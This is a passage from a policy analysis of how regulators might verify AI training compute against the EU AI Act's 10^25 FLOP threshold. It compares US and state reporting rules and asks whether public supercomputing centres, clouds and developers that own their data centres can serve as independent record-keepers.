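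The department proposed its rule for clouds first, in January 2024 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests*, 2024). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), the rule would have required cloud providers to report transactions with foreign persons that could result in a large AI model usable for malicious cyber activity. A US developer renting from a US cloud would have reported its own training runs, and the provider would have had no duty to confirm them.

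A second proposal, in September 2024, covered both AI developers and computing suppliers, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). The proposal called for quarterly reports on relevant activities during the quarter and those planned for the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). A company that no longer met the conditions would have had to keep filing until it had confirmed seven times that nothing had changed.

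With quarterly reports, regulators would not have to work out when a provider knew that it would cross the threshold, as they do in the EU, because the company would have to state its plans on fixed dates. But quarterly reports can be slower than the EU's two-week deadline. If a team decided to extend a run the day after a quarter ended, the government might not hear of it for three months or more, and by then the run could be over.

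Cluster owners would have reported less than a public centre records. The order asked for each cluster's location and total computing power, but not which customers had used it. It applied to clusters above 10^20 operations per second with fast internal networks, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. JUPITER has about a quarter of that capacity. A cluster at the limit, running at 30% of its peak, would perform 10^25 FLOP in less than four days, so many smaller clusters could train a model past the EU's threshold without appearing in the reports. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the limit would miss some clusters capable of training the most advanced models, and point out that the order specified no way to check developers' reports.

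President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before either proposal had become a binding rule.

### Who reports in late 2026

Several US states have since passed laws, but these require developers to do the reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, describe their use of outside assessors, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law does not require them to disclose their total training compute or have it audited. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also places its duties on developers of the largest models rather than on the companies that rent them chips.

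An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring operators of large clusters to identify any customer buying enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. It would also have required developers to hire outside auditors. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and the later law does not include the requirement for operators.

The EU, unlike California, asks for the compute total itself, but only from the model's provider. Under the AI Act, neither a cloud in Frankfurt that rents out the chips for a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP nor JUPITER's operators have to tell the AI Office about the run. No outside auditor has to confirm the provider's figure, although the AI Office can ask how the provider arrived at it.

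EU rules require larger data centres to report their energy use. Heim and colleagues give the threshold as 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, so the rules cover private sites as well as public ones. But a whole site's energy use is very weak evidence about any one model. The Apertus team estimated that its main run used about 5 gigawatt-hours, which suggests roughly 7.5 gigawatt-hours for a run of 10^25 FLOP on similar hardware. A data centre drawing close to a gigawatt, a size that Coles and colleagues mention among announced projects, would use that much in about eight hours.

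### Four tests of independence

If the data are similar and neither kind of operator has to report, public centres can offer a better check only by being more independent of the model's provider. Independence here means that the organisation confirming the compute figure has no stake in the result, keeps the records itself, can interpret them, and is free to disclose them.

A public centre meets the custody test because the project's members cannot alter the times or the hardware in its job entries. Its staff usually know the machine well and may also know the project. During the Apertus campaign, CSCS's engineers combined the training logs with readings from the hardware, so they could have said what a given week of GPU-hours produced. A centre has little freedom to disclose unless the access terms permit it. Whether it has a stake depends on the project.

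A cloud that rents to an unrelated developer is about as good a source of evidence. It has its own billing records and a commercial reason to keep them accurate. It understands the hardware but promises not to look at the customer's code or data, and some clouds now sell "confidential computing", in which the chip prevents the operator from seeing either. The cloud could therefore certify the hours used more easily than the number of tokens processed.

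A cloud provider wants to keep the developer's business. Its fee does not depend on whether the model crosses the threshold, but a developer near 10^25 FLOP is a large customer that might leave if the provider wrote to a regulator. Heim and colleagues found that providers share customer records with other companies to prevent fraud, with outside firms for marketing, and with governments that make an enforceable request. Sending a compute total to the AI Office without such a request does not obviously fit any of these cases.

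Many of the largest developers do not rent from an unrelated company. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, OpenAI had close financial ties with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon. Because both companies in such a partnership gain from fast progress in AI, Heim and colleagues see unusually strong incentives for them to collude on false reports. They recommend extra outside scrutiny, and perhaps rules to keep clouds and developers sufficiently separate.

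A developer that owns its data centres fails both the stake test and the custody test, because it would have to make the notification and its own employees could alter the records. It does have the engineers who understand the records best, and it is free to disclose them. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies might have to monitor and record their internal use as if they were their own customer. This would create usable records that might not otherwise exist, but the developer would still be the one writing them.

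| Test | Public centre | Cloud with an unrelated customer | Developer with its own data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake in the result | Doubtful for flagship projects | Partly, as it wants to keep the customer | No |
| Custody of the records | Yes | Yes | No separate custodian |
| Competence to interpret them | Good, sometimes including the model | Good for hardware, limited for the model | Very good |
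| Freedom to disclose | Only with a legal basis or permission | Mostly on legal demand or with the customer's consent | Yes, but little reason to |

For developers in the last column, regulators would have to look for evidence outside the company. Erben and colleagues suggest mapping known clusters from public announcements and perhaps from reports by chip sellers. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, which together could perform 10^25 FLOP in a little over a day at 30% of peak. Regulators could tell from this that Meta would be able to cross the threshold many times over, but not whether any particular model had crossed it.

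Another suggested method is to estimate training compute from a model's test results. Models trained with more compute tend to make fewer errors on unseen text, so good results on standard tests suggest a large training run. A regulator could use this method for spot checks without any records. But developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less compute, so the estimate would often be too imprecise to show whether a model had reached the threshold.

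### The public centre's own stake

Apertus is a clear reason not to treat a public centre as a neutral source. CSCS built its machine-learning platform to meet the needs of the research programme behind the model. When the model's activation function, a small calculation repeated throughout the network, stopped the training software from running, CSCS engineers wrote a new version for the GPUs and then made it about 20% faster. Screens around the offices showed training progress against the project's deadlines. Coles and colleagues then published a paper on the engineering work, and the first twelve names on it are CSCS staff.

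These people were partners in the project. If the run had been heading for 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, a notification and the duties that follow could have delayed the release, and CSCS had already moved extra nodes to meet the release date. Other centres also want a successful flagship model, because it helps them justify their next machine.

The engineers have a stake in the figure, but it does not clearly favour a low one. A centre gains prestige from a large training run, and Coles and colleagues mention the 6 million GPU-hours in their introduction to show the scale of the achievement. A company whose model is near the threshold bears the cost of compliance, whereas a centre that only supplies the machine does not. This is less reassuring where the centre and the developer belong to the same institution, as with ETH Zurich, or where a release deadline matters to both.

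A stronger reply is that a different office or an outside auditor, rather than the centre's engineers, could export the job entries and confirm the hours. The centre could also send an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's completed job entries. If an administrator later altered an entry, that day's entries would no longer match the fingerprint. The centre could still correct real errors, as CINECA has had to do with its balances, but it would have to record each correction. This would cost very little, and a private cloud could do the same.

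The Commission's position is harder to defend, because it helps to fund EuroHPC, chose the EUROPA consortium and enforces the Act. An official who received an awkward usage total for a European flagship would be assessing evidence about the Commission's own project. Better job records don't remove that conflict, but they might make it harder to ignore, especially if the auditor had to keep a copy outside the Commission and the independent scientific panel could see the same totals. An outside auditor seems worthwhile for a project that the Commission selected, even if the centre's records are sound.

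### How many models the check would cover

Very few models above the threshold would appear in public usage records. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the training compute of notable models, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. Companies developed these models, and none seems to have been trained on a public supercomputer.

Academic work also suggests that no model trained on a public machine has crossed the threshold. Coles and colleagues present Apertus 70B, which stayed below it, as a first for academia at its scale. That claim would be hard to make if a university project had crossed 10^25 FLOP earlier. A company could have trained a model on a public machine without publishing its compute, but the size of known grants makes an unnoticed crossing unlikely.

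Using Epoch AI's data, Erben and colleagues projected how many models would be above the threshold at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across those dates, their ranges ran from 25 to 2,007 models. They did not report how many of these models providers would place on the EU market. Whatever the exact count, one or two European public projects would be a small share of it.

Machine size explains much of this. All 10,752 GH200 chips in Alps would need about 34 days to perform 10^25 FLOP at the utilisation achieved in training Apertus 70B. A private site with 100,000 comparable chips could do it in under four days at 30% of peak performance. Public centres must also share their machines among weather models, physics simulations and hundreds of other projects.

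Checks based on independent records are hardest to apply to models above the threshold. These models mostly come from developers that own their hardware or have close ties with the company that does, so whoever keeps the records has the greatest interest in the result. The most independent records cover cases such as university projects on shared machines or start-ups renting from an unrelated cloud, which are the least likely to reach 10^25 FLOP.

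The public records are still useful despite their low coverage. EUROPA could cross the threshold, and the records would then be evidence about the EU's best-supported language model. A centre's total can also show that a smaller project stayed below the threshold. But a regulator who checked only public centres would examine the organisations with the least compute and leave the largest developers to report on themselves.

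### A standard statement that clouds could copy

Public centres could still help develop a reporting method by being the first to issue usage statements in a fixed format. Each statement would define the billing unit and give the chip type, the number of chips, the start and end dates, the total accelerator-hours and any hours still available. A cloud could fill in the same form from its invoices. Under the voluntary scheme that Erben and colleagues consider, model providers would ask their clouds for usage data, but the clouds could refuse.

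A voluntary statement avoids two of the obstacles to compulsory reporting. The customer asks for it, so the cloud does not break a promise of confidentiality. The statement also works for data centres outside Europe, where the AI Office has little power to demand anything from the operator, because the provider brings it to the EU itself. Under the US approach of compulsory reports on foreign customers, the US government would have learned which European companies were training large models on US clouds. Heim and colleagues recognised that this could cause conflict, and suggested that clouds might report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based.

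If a start-up used 1 million H100 hours on one cloud and 1.2 million on another, all in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips would have performed about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP at full peak speed. The two clouds' statements would therefore prove that the rented chips could not have taken the model past the threshold, and the AI Office would not need to see the start-up's code or training data. If the hours totalled 5 million, the AI Office would also need a measure of utilisation, which some clouds could supply from the chip-activity data they already collect.

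The weakness is that the developer chooses which clouds to ask for statements. A developer that trained on three clouds could submit accurate statements from only two. With customer identification, a regulator could ask every large cloud whether it had served the developer, and would find the third. Under a voluntary scheme, the AI Office could at least use a formal request for information to require the developer to declare that its list of machines is complete. The developer would then risk a fine for leaving one out, and a former employee or the third cloud could expose the omission.

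The form would help least with developers that own their machines. Google or Meta could complete it, but nobody outside the company would have signed it. An equivalent for them would need an outside auditor, chosen or at least approved by someone other than the developer, with access to the company's scheduler and power readings. Erben and colleagues also discuss chips that would log AI work for inspectors, but the technology does not exist yet and would need chipmakers and governments around the world to cooperate.
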